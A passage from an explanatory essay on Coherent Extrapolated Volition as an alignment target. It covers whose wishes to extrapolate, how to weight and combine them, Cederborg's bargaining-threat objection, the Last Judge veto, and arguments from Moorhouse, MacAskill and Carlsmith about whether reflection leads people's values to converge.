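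The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. The AI works out which of their own desires people would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if they would want that. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an initial dynamic. It is meant to find out what arrangement humanity would choose, which might be quite different from CEV.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes.

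Within two days of writing these rules, he had doubts about them. If every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never escape the programmers' first attempt, since people would have to compromise even on how to stop requiring compromise. He therefore moved the rules about agreement from the required core to the features that a good future might have. He still required that the AI not force an answer, and that the attempt fail safely if people turn out to want nothing coherent.

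### Agreement on a method

Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the political purpose of CEV by comparison with two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other believes it is a million times smaller. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would consider a compromise figure wrong by a factor of a thousand. But both could accept an AI that finds the mass by weighing the evidence according to the rules of probability, especially before it has announced an answer.

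Ruth would similarly have trouble persuading strangers that an AI should follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Ines's. They would need some reason to think Ruth's wishes are closer to their own. Without one, extrapolating everyone's wishes is an obvious compromise.

Yudkowsky tests this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless. They could tell him to consult the person he would become with more knowledge and thought, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. He would give them the same advice. If both sides follow it, neither can impose its values on the other.

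This argument holds even if neither side expects reflection to prove it right. Suppose two groups could fight for control of an AI, each with an even chance of winning, and the fight would destroy half of what the winner gains. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a full victory to each group. A procedure that gives each an even chance of getting its way is worth 0.5. If the two groups turn out to want the same things, the procedure is worth even more.

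The comparison with the scientists is weaker when people are not asking the same question. The electron's mass does not depend on what anyone wants, but Arbital's article concedes that people probably do not all have the same moral question implicitly in mind. Ruth and Ines may also accept the procedure because each expects it to vindicate her. They cannot both be right, so if each is 80 per cent sure, at least one is overconfident. Their agreement on a method would then conceal their disagreement, as their original phrase did, until the AI produced an answer. Yudkowsky's imagined terrorists are in this position, because they want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam.

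A utilitarian critique titled *CEV* doubts that the proposal will ever be carried out, because power politics, economics and Darwinian selection shape the world more than moral philosophers do. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the programmers are already cautious and willing to share control. Even such programmers would have to settle many details, and anyone who can predict how a detail affects the result has a reason to argue about it.

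### Whose wishes count, and for how much

The extrapolation base is the set of people or other beings whose wishes the AI starts from. Arbital's article proposes everyone now alive. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, their extrapolated selves could give animals one, whereas if including animals from the start were a mistake, it could be permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things.

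The article acknowledges that both arguments for leaving out animals would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The builders could also include everyone else later if that seemed right, and other people might also want terrible things. Its reason for treating animals differently is political: animals do not fund the project and will not get angry at people who try to take over the world. But infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI cannot object either, and the article includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems a worse way to behave than ignoring the dead. An advocate for animals could argue that ignoring animals is also worse than ignoring the dead.

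Ines could object that this base gives no votes to the happy beings who might exist. Their only representatives are living people such as Ines, who may be outnumbered. Ruth would find the base natural.

A commenter on the article listed five ways to assign weight and imagined a supporter for several of them. The table adds what each would mean in practice.

| Basis for weight | Likely effect |
|---|---|
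| Equal weight for each living person | Researchers, investors and regulators lose most of their present influence |
| Equal weight for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate | Other animals may outvote humans |
| Current influence in the world | Rich and powerful people keep their advantage |
| Equal weight for every human who has ever lived | The living have less than a tenth of the weight |
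| Weight for people who would have existed in future generations | People with many children may gain |

The commenter thought none of these was obvious enough for everyone to settle on without argument. If the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, it might be better to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would not do this, because the head of a government or an AI company might go from a decisive say to one vote in about eight billion. Someone who supports CEV because it is fair would therefore want different weights from someone who supports it because it keeps the peace.

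Others might give more weight to the wise. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes this, because programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy. The wise could not supply the definition either, because the AI would need one to identify them. He would rather improve everybody than select a few.

It matters less whose wishes are extrapolated if nearly anyone's would lead to a good future. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that most people, including most of those considered evil, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing beings. It explains much of a dictator's cruelty as a means of staying in power. The essay still favours broad representation, partly to avoid an arms race. One commenter replied that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and rated a future under Putin's AI as worse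 than extinction.

### Which improvements, and how far to take them

The choice of improvements can be as controversial as the choice of weights. Arbital's article lists three improvements: more knowledge, exposure to more arguments, and better self-knowledge, perhaps with more self-control. It includes nothing like growing up together, which Yudkowsky had considered essential. Someone who thinks living with others makes people kinder would want to restore it, but a member of a small religious community might fear that the community's values would not survive if its members grew up with everyone else.

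Predicting what someone would want with more self-control raises the question of which part of them should control the rest. In Fred's case, the AI follows his belief that hatred never justifies killing. Another man might think revenge is a duty and wish he were less squeamish about it, and the same method would make him more vengeful. A programmer could extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, but Yudkowsky objects that this replaces the person's judgement with the programmer's.

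Yudkowsky's solution is to ask people which of their desires the AI should count, but their answer may depend on whether the AI asks before or after informing them. Suppose a believer regards doubt as a temptation and would tell the AI to ignore any doubts. After learning more history and science, the same person would want their doubts counted. Their faith survives if the AI asks first, but may not survive if it informs them first. Yudkowsky would allow the AI to try a second order if the first fails to give a coherent result, so a programmer's choice of which to try first could determine whether the faith survives.

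The result also depends on how far the procedure extrapolates. Suppose Ruth and Ines disagree now about creating happy beings. At medium distance, after a year of argument, Ruth would come to agree with Ines. At long distance, after a thousand years, both would want something that neither can now understand. Yudkowsky would let people's medium-distance volitions decide whether to go further, because he would want a comprehensible reason before handing the world to an incomprehensible will. Ruth might object that this leaves the decision to a version of her that already agrees with Ines.

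### How to combine different wishes

If a procedure counts how strongly people want something as well as how many want it, somebody has to measure that strength. Suppose 60 per cent of people mildly want something, with a strength of 1 each, and 10 per cent oppose it with a strength of 7. The opponents win by 70 to 60, but they would lose by 60 to 50 if their strength were measured as 5. Yudkowsky suggests that wishes should count for more when people support them with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. A calm person with a worked-out view and an angry person without one could each object to how the AI weighs emotion against philosophy.

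A simpler plan would be to carry out each person's extrapolated wishes separately. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it would be irreversible. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules that govern how they interact. He also worries about infants, whose wishes might not include growing into ordinary humans. A libertarian would object that a collective procedure violates people's rights by letting a majority coerce them, and Yudkowsky admits that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct.

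He also refused to write a bill of rights into CEV. He expected humanity to add one, but he thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. People who consider a right inalienable will not want it to depend on a prediction of what most people would think.

Arbital's article suggests combining wishes through a parliament. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed this in 2009 for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote, as *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea using proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. In the version for CEV, the delegates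 represent people instead of theories.

Bargaining lets a minority concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. A small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could probably prevent it, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply everything else they wanted. But bargaining could also help a small group that strongly wants to hurt people.

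### What one per cent of people could demand

Cederborg (2023) explained this danger in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Delegates in the parliament must bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, even though it will not. This rule protects minorities, because a narrow majority could otherwise do whatever it liked to everyone else. But it also means the bargaining starts from the result of a lottery in which anyone might become dictator.

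Suppose 99 per cent of people agree on a good outcome, which is worth 1 to each of them, and an empty universe is worth 0. The other 1 per cent sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. For the majority, the lottery is worth:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The majority would therefore accept an empty universe rather than face the lottery. They would also let the 1 per cent use every resource as they please, so long as nobody suffers for it. If the hell were 10,000 times as bad, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and the majority would accept a lesser hell worth −50 to escape it. In Cederborg's example, fanatics who believe that heretics deserve torture give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in return for a lesser one. The lesser punishment can be of any severity, provided the AI can devise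 something far worse.

These figures show what the majority would accept, but it may not need to give up that much. Suppose the 1 per cent value their hell at 1 and full control of the universe's resources for harmless projects at 0.5, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. The lottery is worth 0.01 to them, so 2 per cent of the resources would satisfy them. Any share from 2 to 100 per cent leaves both sides at least as well off as the lottery, so the result depends on how the delegates bargain.

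A standard rule chooses the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the lottery. It gives the 1 per cent just over half of the resources if each side counts as one negotiator, but only about 3 per cent if every person does. If the hell is 10,000 times as bad, the 1 per cent get everything even when every person counts as a negotiator. A careful choice of bargaining rule therefore helps against moderate threats but not extreme ones, and a superintelligence could carry out very extreme threats.

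In a 2023 note added to Arbital's article, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it probably wasn't a good thing for ordinary humans to attempt anyway. His concession concerns one way of combining wishes, and the 2004 proposal did not include a parliament. But Cederborg thinks any AI that does what a group wants has a related flaw. It would adopt other people's preferences about a given person, whom he calls Steve, while Steve had almost no say in which ones it adopted.

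His remedy is to ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. Everyone else in the base would have the same protection. This removes the fanatics' threat, but people could still disagree about what concern for well-being includes. Daniel wants to override the patient's refusal for the patient's own good, so the AI would count his wish without the patient's approval. Ruth would say the rule ought to exclude wishes like Daniel's. The rule also protects only people in the base. If someone wants to create new people and mistreat them, the victims have no say because they do not exist yet.

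### Who may inspect or stop the result

Yudkowsky had considered a similar danger in 2004. If only 20 per cent of people turned out to be kind on reflection, the other 80 per cent might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent beings and torture them. He accepted that this could happen but refused to adjust CEV to prevent it, because adjusting it just to get the right answer would defeat the purpose of asking humanity.

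He did allow an off switch. A Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try another starting point, such as an idealized generic human, but should make at most three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

A judge could make the mistake of stopping a good result or of refusing to look at a bad one. Arbital's article gives the example of ancient Greeks who design a CEV, look at the result, and are horrified that nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. Yudkowsky similarly notes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. If the Greeks stop the CEV, they keep their own moral errors. If they refuse on principle to look, a fault in their design may turn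 the world into paperclips. Someone who fears technical mistakes would therefore want a judge, while someone whose values the judge does not share might prefer none.

The article also offers a three-stage answer to what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of people would on reflection allow the abuse of artificial people:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on earth. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and they approve or reject the first result as a whole. If they approve, it takes effect.
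2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people that would act alone, without concern for others, if they had the power. The contributors vote on this version too.
3. If they reject both, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors cannot edit the result. To keep the check from influencing what it checks, the AI ignores people's worries about being vetoed and the contributors' hopes that rejecting one version will get them a better one. The justification for the second stage is that selfish people cannot consistently complain about being excluded, because if it is acceptable to act alone without regard for others, then the contributors may exclude selfish people.

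That reply works only against people who would disregard others. Someone who cares about everyone but never had a chance to contribute could fairly object to the veto. Contributors might also disagree about their weights, because the article suggests measuring what each person achieved, what they could have expected to achieve, or how much they did compared with what they could have done. If Ruth gives $900,000 of her $9 million and Daniel gives $90,000 of his $100,000, Ruth counts ten times as much as Daniel by amount, but he counts nine times as much as her by share. The veto protects the values of whoever these rules favour, and a project run by selfish people could use it to block a kind result.

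### What happens where wishes diverge

Defenders of CEV do not claim that everyone's wishes will coincide. In a remark quoted on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people want. Where reflection could lead to several outcomes, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself", which means keeping good-enough versions of each available. This approach is meant to work whether or not people's idealized values would converge.

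Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) works well when people disagree about things each person can choose separately, such as pizza toppings. If everyone wants to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making AI, an AI following CEV can prevent that disaster and still let each person choose a topping. Yudkowsky hoped CEV would mostly provide this kind of emergency help and leave people to decide their own future.

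The patient's case is harder because the AI cannot keep both options open. If it waits for Ruth and Daniel to agree, the pain goes on, as it would if Ruth's view had won. For such cases, Arbital's article uses the example of two people who ask for juice but must both be given the same kind. It suggests that a helper look for a juice they both like or, failing that, one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, then flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. A coin would give Ruth and Daniel equal chances, but Ruth could object that a patient's right to refuse should not depend on chance.

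Resources raise the same problem on a larger scale. The commenter who listed the rival weightings accepted that a superintelligence might create enough wealth for everyone to live a happy, normal life. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and satisfying nearly any such wish takes resources that someone else could use differently.

Suppose there are 100 galaxies. Ruth wants to give existing people everything they could want, which takes one galaxy, and she does not care what happens to the others. Ines wants to fill as many as possible with happy beings. If the AI leaves 99 galaxies untouched until everyone agrees, Ruth loses nothing, but Ines loses nearly everything. Ines would lose less by waiting if the galaxies kept their value and people eventually reached a decision, but the AI would need a rule for what to do if they never did.

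Ruth and Ines could settle this by giving Ines the 99 galaxies. This would be a simple case of moral trade, in which people with different values each give way where they care less. It would fail if a third person believed that creating beings who might suffer is wrong, however happy most of them would be. This person would want all 99 galaxies left empty. A rule that requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about would favour this person over Ines. Ines could reply that leaving the galaxies empty prevents an enormous amount of happiness, so the rule should favour filling them. To apply the rule, the AI would first have to decide whether leaving the galaxies empty or filling them counts as doing nothing.

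## Arguments over whether reflection leads people to the same values

If Ruth, Ines and the person who wants 99 galaxies to stay empty came to want the same thing, they would need no rule for breaking ties. Convergence means that people who start from different values reach the same or nearly the same values by reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, give the fullest recent case against expecting convergence. They consider whether most people with power would, in good conditions, form an accurate view of what makes the future good, and whether they would also want to act on it. The questions are separate because people could share a view and do nothing about it.

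### Mistakes that reflection would correct

Many moral disputes rest on mistakes of fact or logic. Ruth and Daniel's dispute over the patient might rest on a mistake of fact. In a mistake of logic, someone may hold two conflicting opinions and give one up as soon as a friend points out the conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help with both kinds of error. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that humans may do philosophy about as well as dogs walk on their hind legs. If so, centuries of moral disagreement are weak evidence of what better thinkers would conclude.

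People also already agree on a lot, since nearly everyone wants more health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these are mostly means to other ends. Good health helps a person whether welfare consists of pleasure or of satisfied preferences, so supporters of both theories will fund the same hospital. Once technology has cured most diseases, the two groups will turn to what they value for its own sake. A life designed for pleasure might become unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, and a preference theorist might think it worse than an ordinary healthy life.

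Social pressure may explain some of the agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice. Members' opinions changed after the practice did, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people agree partly because they would be penalized for disagreeing, their views could diverge again once that pressure eases.

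Hardly anyone has reflected for long, so people's values may not have had time to move far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set off from the same spot. Whatever directions they take, they are still close together after ten metres, but they can be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Future people may also redesign their own minds or take advice from AIs with different training, which would let their values diverge much further than people's values can today.

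This is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it applies equally to present disagreement. If people have barely begun to reflect, Ruth and Ines's current disagreement is weak evidence about whether they would agree after more reflection.

Some people would not want to act on the results of their reflection. If Daniel suspected that after a thousand years of thought he would give his partner's interests no more weight than a stranger's, he would probably still buy his partner a birthday present. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most people would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect it not to change their minds, or see their reflective selves as alien and unwelcome. An AI could try to explain the reasoning, but that might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An extrapolation procedure avoids part of this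 problem because it predicts people's reflection without waiting for them to do it, but they would still have to live with the result.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, better reasoners should tend to find those truths. In 1994, the philosopher Michael Smith argued in the other direction, from agreement to truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes his argument that people agree more than they used to about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and that the best explanation is that there are moral truths for them to discover. Michael Huemer has drawn a similar conclusion from the worldwide spread of liberal values. If Smith and Huemer are right, the trend should continue as people learn more.

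This kind of argument is convincing only if it explains the spread of liberal values better than its rivals do, and Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three rival explanations. Liberal values may have spread by historical accident, so that if the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic. They may suit post-industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop when human labour loses its economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may give countries an incentive to conform. All three causes are arational, meaning that they produce agreement without anyone finding a better argument. To rule them out, Smith's defenders would need historical evidence about why people changed their minds. For example, it would help if many slaveholders had accepted arguments against slavery while they were still getting rich from it.

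People may also overestimate how much progress there has been, because they judge the past by values they inherited from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of orange glints on the water pointing straight at them. History can seem to lead towards a person's own values in the same way.

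Someone with other values would judge this history differently. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might regret that families have become smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that more than a billion people would now live in the United States if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. The same utilitarian would count the growth of factory farming as a moral disaster. Past reforms also owed much to people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens and the happy beings that Ines wants to create cannot do this, so whatever drove those reforms may not work for them.

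Even if everyone discovered the moral truth, they might not act on it. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that morality is demanding could avoid being motivated by it by refusing to learn what it requires. Externalists hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, as when people accept that they should give more to charity but don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a true morality would probably strike most people as very strange. On their view, moral realism makes people more likely to share moral beliefs but less likely to want what those beliefs require.

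If an extrapolation procedure gives everyone's extrapolated self all the relevant facts, nobody can avoid the truth by refusing to learn it, so internalists could expect the procedure to produce shared motives. If the externalists are right, the designer has to choose between predicting what people would believe is good and predicting what they would want. Ruth might come to agree with Ines that creating happy beings is good but, unlike Ines, still not want the AI to create any.

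### Pressures towards agreement without moral truths

People who reject moral realism can still hope that reflection will lead people's values to converge. Humans share an evolutionary history, and every society has to solve similar problems of living together, such as preventing theft and sharing resources. People often find that the views they reach after long thought rest on arguments their earlier selves would have found persuasive. Many also give extra weight to the opinions of thoughtful people who have considered a question for longer. They would have little reason to do so if they thought reflection moved people in random directions.

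These points give more reason to expect agreement on rules than on ends. A society that wants as many temples as possible and one that wants as much forest as possible could both ban theft, but they would still fight over land. As for persuasion, people who learn from one another usually share a culture and a way of arguing, so their agreement may show only how much they had in common at the start.

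Growing wealth could also lead people to give away a larger share of their money, because they run out of personal uses for it more quickly than they run out of ways to help others. Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this with a formula in which satisfaction equals *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what a person spends on themselves, *y* is what they spend on others, and *f* flattens out as *x* grows. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 1,000 × ln *x*. An extra unit of personal spending then adds 1,000/*x* to satisfaction, while a unit given away adds 1, so people spend the first 1,000 on themselves and give away the rest. They give away half of an income of 2,000 and 99.9 per cent of an income of a million, although their values have not changed.

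Current evidence supports this only weakly. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish wishes may never be fully satisfied, such as living in bliss for as long as possible or owning more galaxies than a rival. Even if everyone gave generously, Ines would pay for new happy beings and the person who wants the galaxies empty would pay to prevent them, so great wealth would make their disagreement matter more.

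Patient people may also gain influence over time. Someone who cares about the distant future has reason to save, so their wealth tends to grow faster. Suppose a patient group starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years the group owns 57 per cent. The world's resources would then serve more similar values, though nobody would have changed their mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people can patiently serve a mistaken ideology, and that the most important decisions may come long before 500 years have passed.

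Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay told them that, after reflecting, they expected to want other people's wishes fulfilled. People's aims would then converge even if there were no moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever. Both children will change a great deal, and neither can know whether they will still like each other. The comparison is a little unfair to people who already care about others' wishes for their own sake, since they can want someone to do well without staying similar to them. But a person could want someone else to be happy and still not want to fill a galaxy for them.

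### Two utilitarians who want different futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if reflection leads two people to accept classical utilitarianism, they may still disagree about what a good future looks like. The theory says that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. The two people also need to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The theory does not rank experiences, so the ranking is a free parameter, a choice that a moral view must make but that its general principles do not settle.

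The two have no obvious way to measure the pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared pleasures as different as drinking when very thirsty, hearing music, solving a hard puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy. He found no distinctive quality that they all share. Another suggested measure, how strongly an experience attracts the person who has it, does not always match how much that person values it. People value some experiences that do not attract them, such as hard exercise or leaving their comfort zone, and they can crave an experience without thinking it worth having.

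For example, Ines and Tomas might both be classical utilitarians who agree on every fact, including that one unit of energy can produce either ten hours of calm contentment or one hour of ecstasy. Ines thinks an hour of ecstasy is worth five hours of contentment, while Tomas thinks it is worth 20. Ines would therefore use all the energy for contentment, which she values at 10 per unit against 5 for ecstasy, and Tomas would use it all for ecstasy, which he values at 20 against 10 for contentment. Each thinks the other's plan would waste half the value the energy could produce, solely because they rank the two pleasures differently.

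The loss could be much larger with millions of possible experiences to choose from. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few kinds of experience probably produce far more value for the resources they use than nearly all the others. Two people who chose different kinds would each see the other's future as mostly wasted.

A realist can answer that one ranking is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a view they call meta-ethical hedonism, which holds that goodness is a property of experiences and that people perceive it directly when they have those experiences. Ines and Tomas could then settle the matter by trying both experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this view but do not think anyone should be confident in it. If it is false, Ines and Tomas might each try both and keep their original rankings.

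How closely people's values need to match depends on how much they would lose if the future only nearly fit their own. Moorhouse and MacAskill's pessimism assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, which they argue for in a companion essay. People with modest wishes can reject this premise. In a later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described several consistent ways to remain hopeful. A person might trust that whatever guides the future will discover what is valuable, or that it will reflect much as they would. Others might be content if their own part of the universe goes well and nothing repugnant happens elsewhere, or might want things that everyone else can easily provide. Only the first two positions depend on convergence. Moorhouse thinks all of them are weaker than they look, though not hopeless.

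### Choosing an ideal self

Ines and Tomas reached the same theory by reflecting, but people may also disagree about how to reflect. Some would trust a simple theory over a strong intuition about a particular case, and others would do the reverse. They may differ over which arguments should persuade them, or how far they are willing to move from what they want now. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat these choices as further free parameters, which a person has to settle before reflection can give an answer.

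Idealized preferences are those a person would have after some specified improvement in knowledge, reasoning or character. Philosophers often appeal to them to defend subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because the person wants them. Actual wants are an unreliable guide to what is good for someone, as when Fred asked for the wrong box, so these philosophers ask what the person would want if they knew more.

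In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch objected to this step. Sobel (2009) summarizes and answers that paper in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. People check the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time and a working watch shows it more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check the batteries. Similarly, if desires make things good, a subjectivist seems to have no reason to correct them. If corrected desires are a better guide to something that was already good, subjectivism is false. Enoch allowed that subjectivists are in a stronger position if they openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

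Sobel replies that better information shows people what their options are really like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream a person likes best will have them cleanse their palate between flavours and will vary the order of tasting, without needing to think that one flavour is correct. This is a good answer for ice cream and for Fred's boxes, but it justifies only giving people an accurate idea of each option. Designers of extrapolation procedures usually want to do more, such as make people more consistent or more like the people they wish they were. The answer also works less well for some questions. Ruth, for example, could know exactly what the life of a new happy being would feel like and still think that creating it does nobody any good.

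Full information may not lead even one person to a single answer. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) describes an agent called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, friendship and intellectual stimulation, and cares intensely about the environment. Many lives would satisfy these desires about equally well. Greenie could become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist who enjoys the company of fellow terrorists and finds great meaning in blowing up power stations. Each of these is a possible ideal self, and although the biologist might get on with a conservationist, the terrorist would despise them both.

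Horne concludes that the actual Greenie is free to choose which ideal self to treat as an authority. Deciding what to do is then partly deciding who to be. If that is right, whether two people converge depends on their choices as well as on what they learn, so Greenie and her neighbour could start with the same desires and information and end as enemies.

It is hard to choose neutrally between ways of reflecting. Suppose Ruth could spend ten years in a monastery or ten years working in a hospital. She would leave the monastery thinking that individual choice matters very little, and the hospital thinking that hardly anything matters more. Either way, she would approve of the training that shaped her, so her later approval cannot settle which to choose. Even brainwashing can leave someone glad of it. Ruth could decide now, but she may have no view, or one she would abandon if she knew more.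 An idealized Ruth could decide only after somebody had settled how to idealize her. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who cite Joe Carlsmith's longer 2021 argument along these lines, conclude that removing factual errors and contradictions is far too weak to guarantee convergence.

That conclusion leaves room for partial agreement. Perhaps every version of Ruth that she would take seriously thinks it wrong to torture patients, even though they disagree about whether to override a refusal. An AI could confidently act on the shared judgement about torture. Similarly, nearly all of humanity's possible ideal selves might reject certain futures while disagreeing about which is best.

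### If small differences are ruinous between humans and AI

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, so an AI with slightly wrong values would be disastrous. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks why the same reasoning would not apply between two humans, since it sets no minimum for how much their values must differ for the outcome to be disastrous.

Yudkowsky's examples of lost value include a future that repeats one excellent experience forever and one in which people live happily in machines that cut them off from reality. Carlsmith has friends who would accept such futures. If these friends still accepted them after reflection, they would be to Yudkowsky roughly what an AI that makes paperclips is to everyone else.

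The usual reply is that reflection would lead humans to the same values. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also points out that standard reasons for expecting AIs to diverge seem to apply to humans. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that contact with reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct values. His colleague Nate Soares expects the first human-level AIs to have a tangle of conflicting impulses, and their final goals to depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Human minds look much like that too. Humans do have similar genes, bodies and upbringings, but it is an open question whether those similarities are enough to make their values converge. Carlsmith suggests that even classical utilitarians might split into camps that want slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure,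 much as Ines and Tomas did.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should distrust everyone else, and even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly but permanently change their values. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, if given unlimited power, would create something far better than paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him has to explain where the argument goes wrong, and that explanation may also apply to AI. If moderate differences between humans' values are harmless, moderate differences between human and AI values may be too. If good reasoning leads humans to the same values, it might also lead AIs that reason well to those values.

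The remaining possibility is that humans converge with one another because of their shared nature, but AIs do not converge with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this popular view less plausible than it seems. They argue that if the best future is a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something in the world, such as much better arguments for one moral view, would have to lead people there, and it would probably lead other kinds of mind there too. They therefore think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or many humans, aliens and AIs do.

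They recommend acting mostly as if there will be broad convergence, because people can do more good if there is. In their example, someone who multiplied their own power a hundredfold in a world without convergence would raise the value of the future, by their own standards, from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it could be. In a world with broad convergence, the same person could do more by slightly improving everyone's chances. This is good advice for people who are unsure what they value, but people with firm convictions have more to lose, since open-ended reflection might replace values they would have fought for.

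How much harm a small difference in values does can depend on what is physically possible. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, which presents work by researchers at Dovetail Research, considers agents that value all the same things as humans but trade them off at different rates. One example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A combination of the two is efficient if neither can be increased without reducing the other. The researchers prove that any efficient combination can be the favourite of some such agent. One such agent would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The theorem shows that these agents are possible, but doesn't show how likely they are.

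For two people with milder differences, the loss can be modest. Let *r* be the amount of pain relief in a society and *c* the amount of respect for people's choices. Ruth wants to maximize *r* + 2*c*, and Daniel wants to maximize 2*r* + *c*. Suppose the possible combinations are those with *r*² + *c*² ≤ 1, so that the more people have of one good, the more of the other they must give up to increase it further. Daniel would pick *r* = 0.89 and *c* = 0.45. By Ruth's values this scores 1.79, which is 80 per cent of the 2.24 she could have had. If the limit were *r* + *c* ≤ 1 instead, Daniel would give up respect for choices altogether, and Ruth would get only 50 per cent of her maximum, even though the two disagree by the same amount as before. She gets at least half in both cases because she also cares about pain relief.

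Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited power. People with different values have usually kept one another in check, and have not needed to find out what each would do as dictator of the universe. A commenter on his essay added that if adding agents with different values to the world were always dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which most people do not believe.

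### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views. In the mathematical version, everyone starts at the same point on a plane and wanders independently, so people typically disagree more the longer they reflect. If each person takes *n* steps of length 1 in random directions, the gap between two people is the sum of 2*n* independent steps, *n* from each. These steps are as likely to cancel as to reinforce one another, so the average squared gap is 2*n* and the typical gap is √(2*n*), which is about 4.5 after 10 steps and 141 after 10,000.

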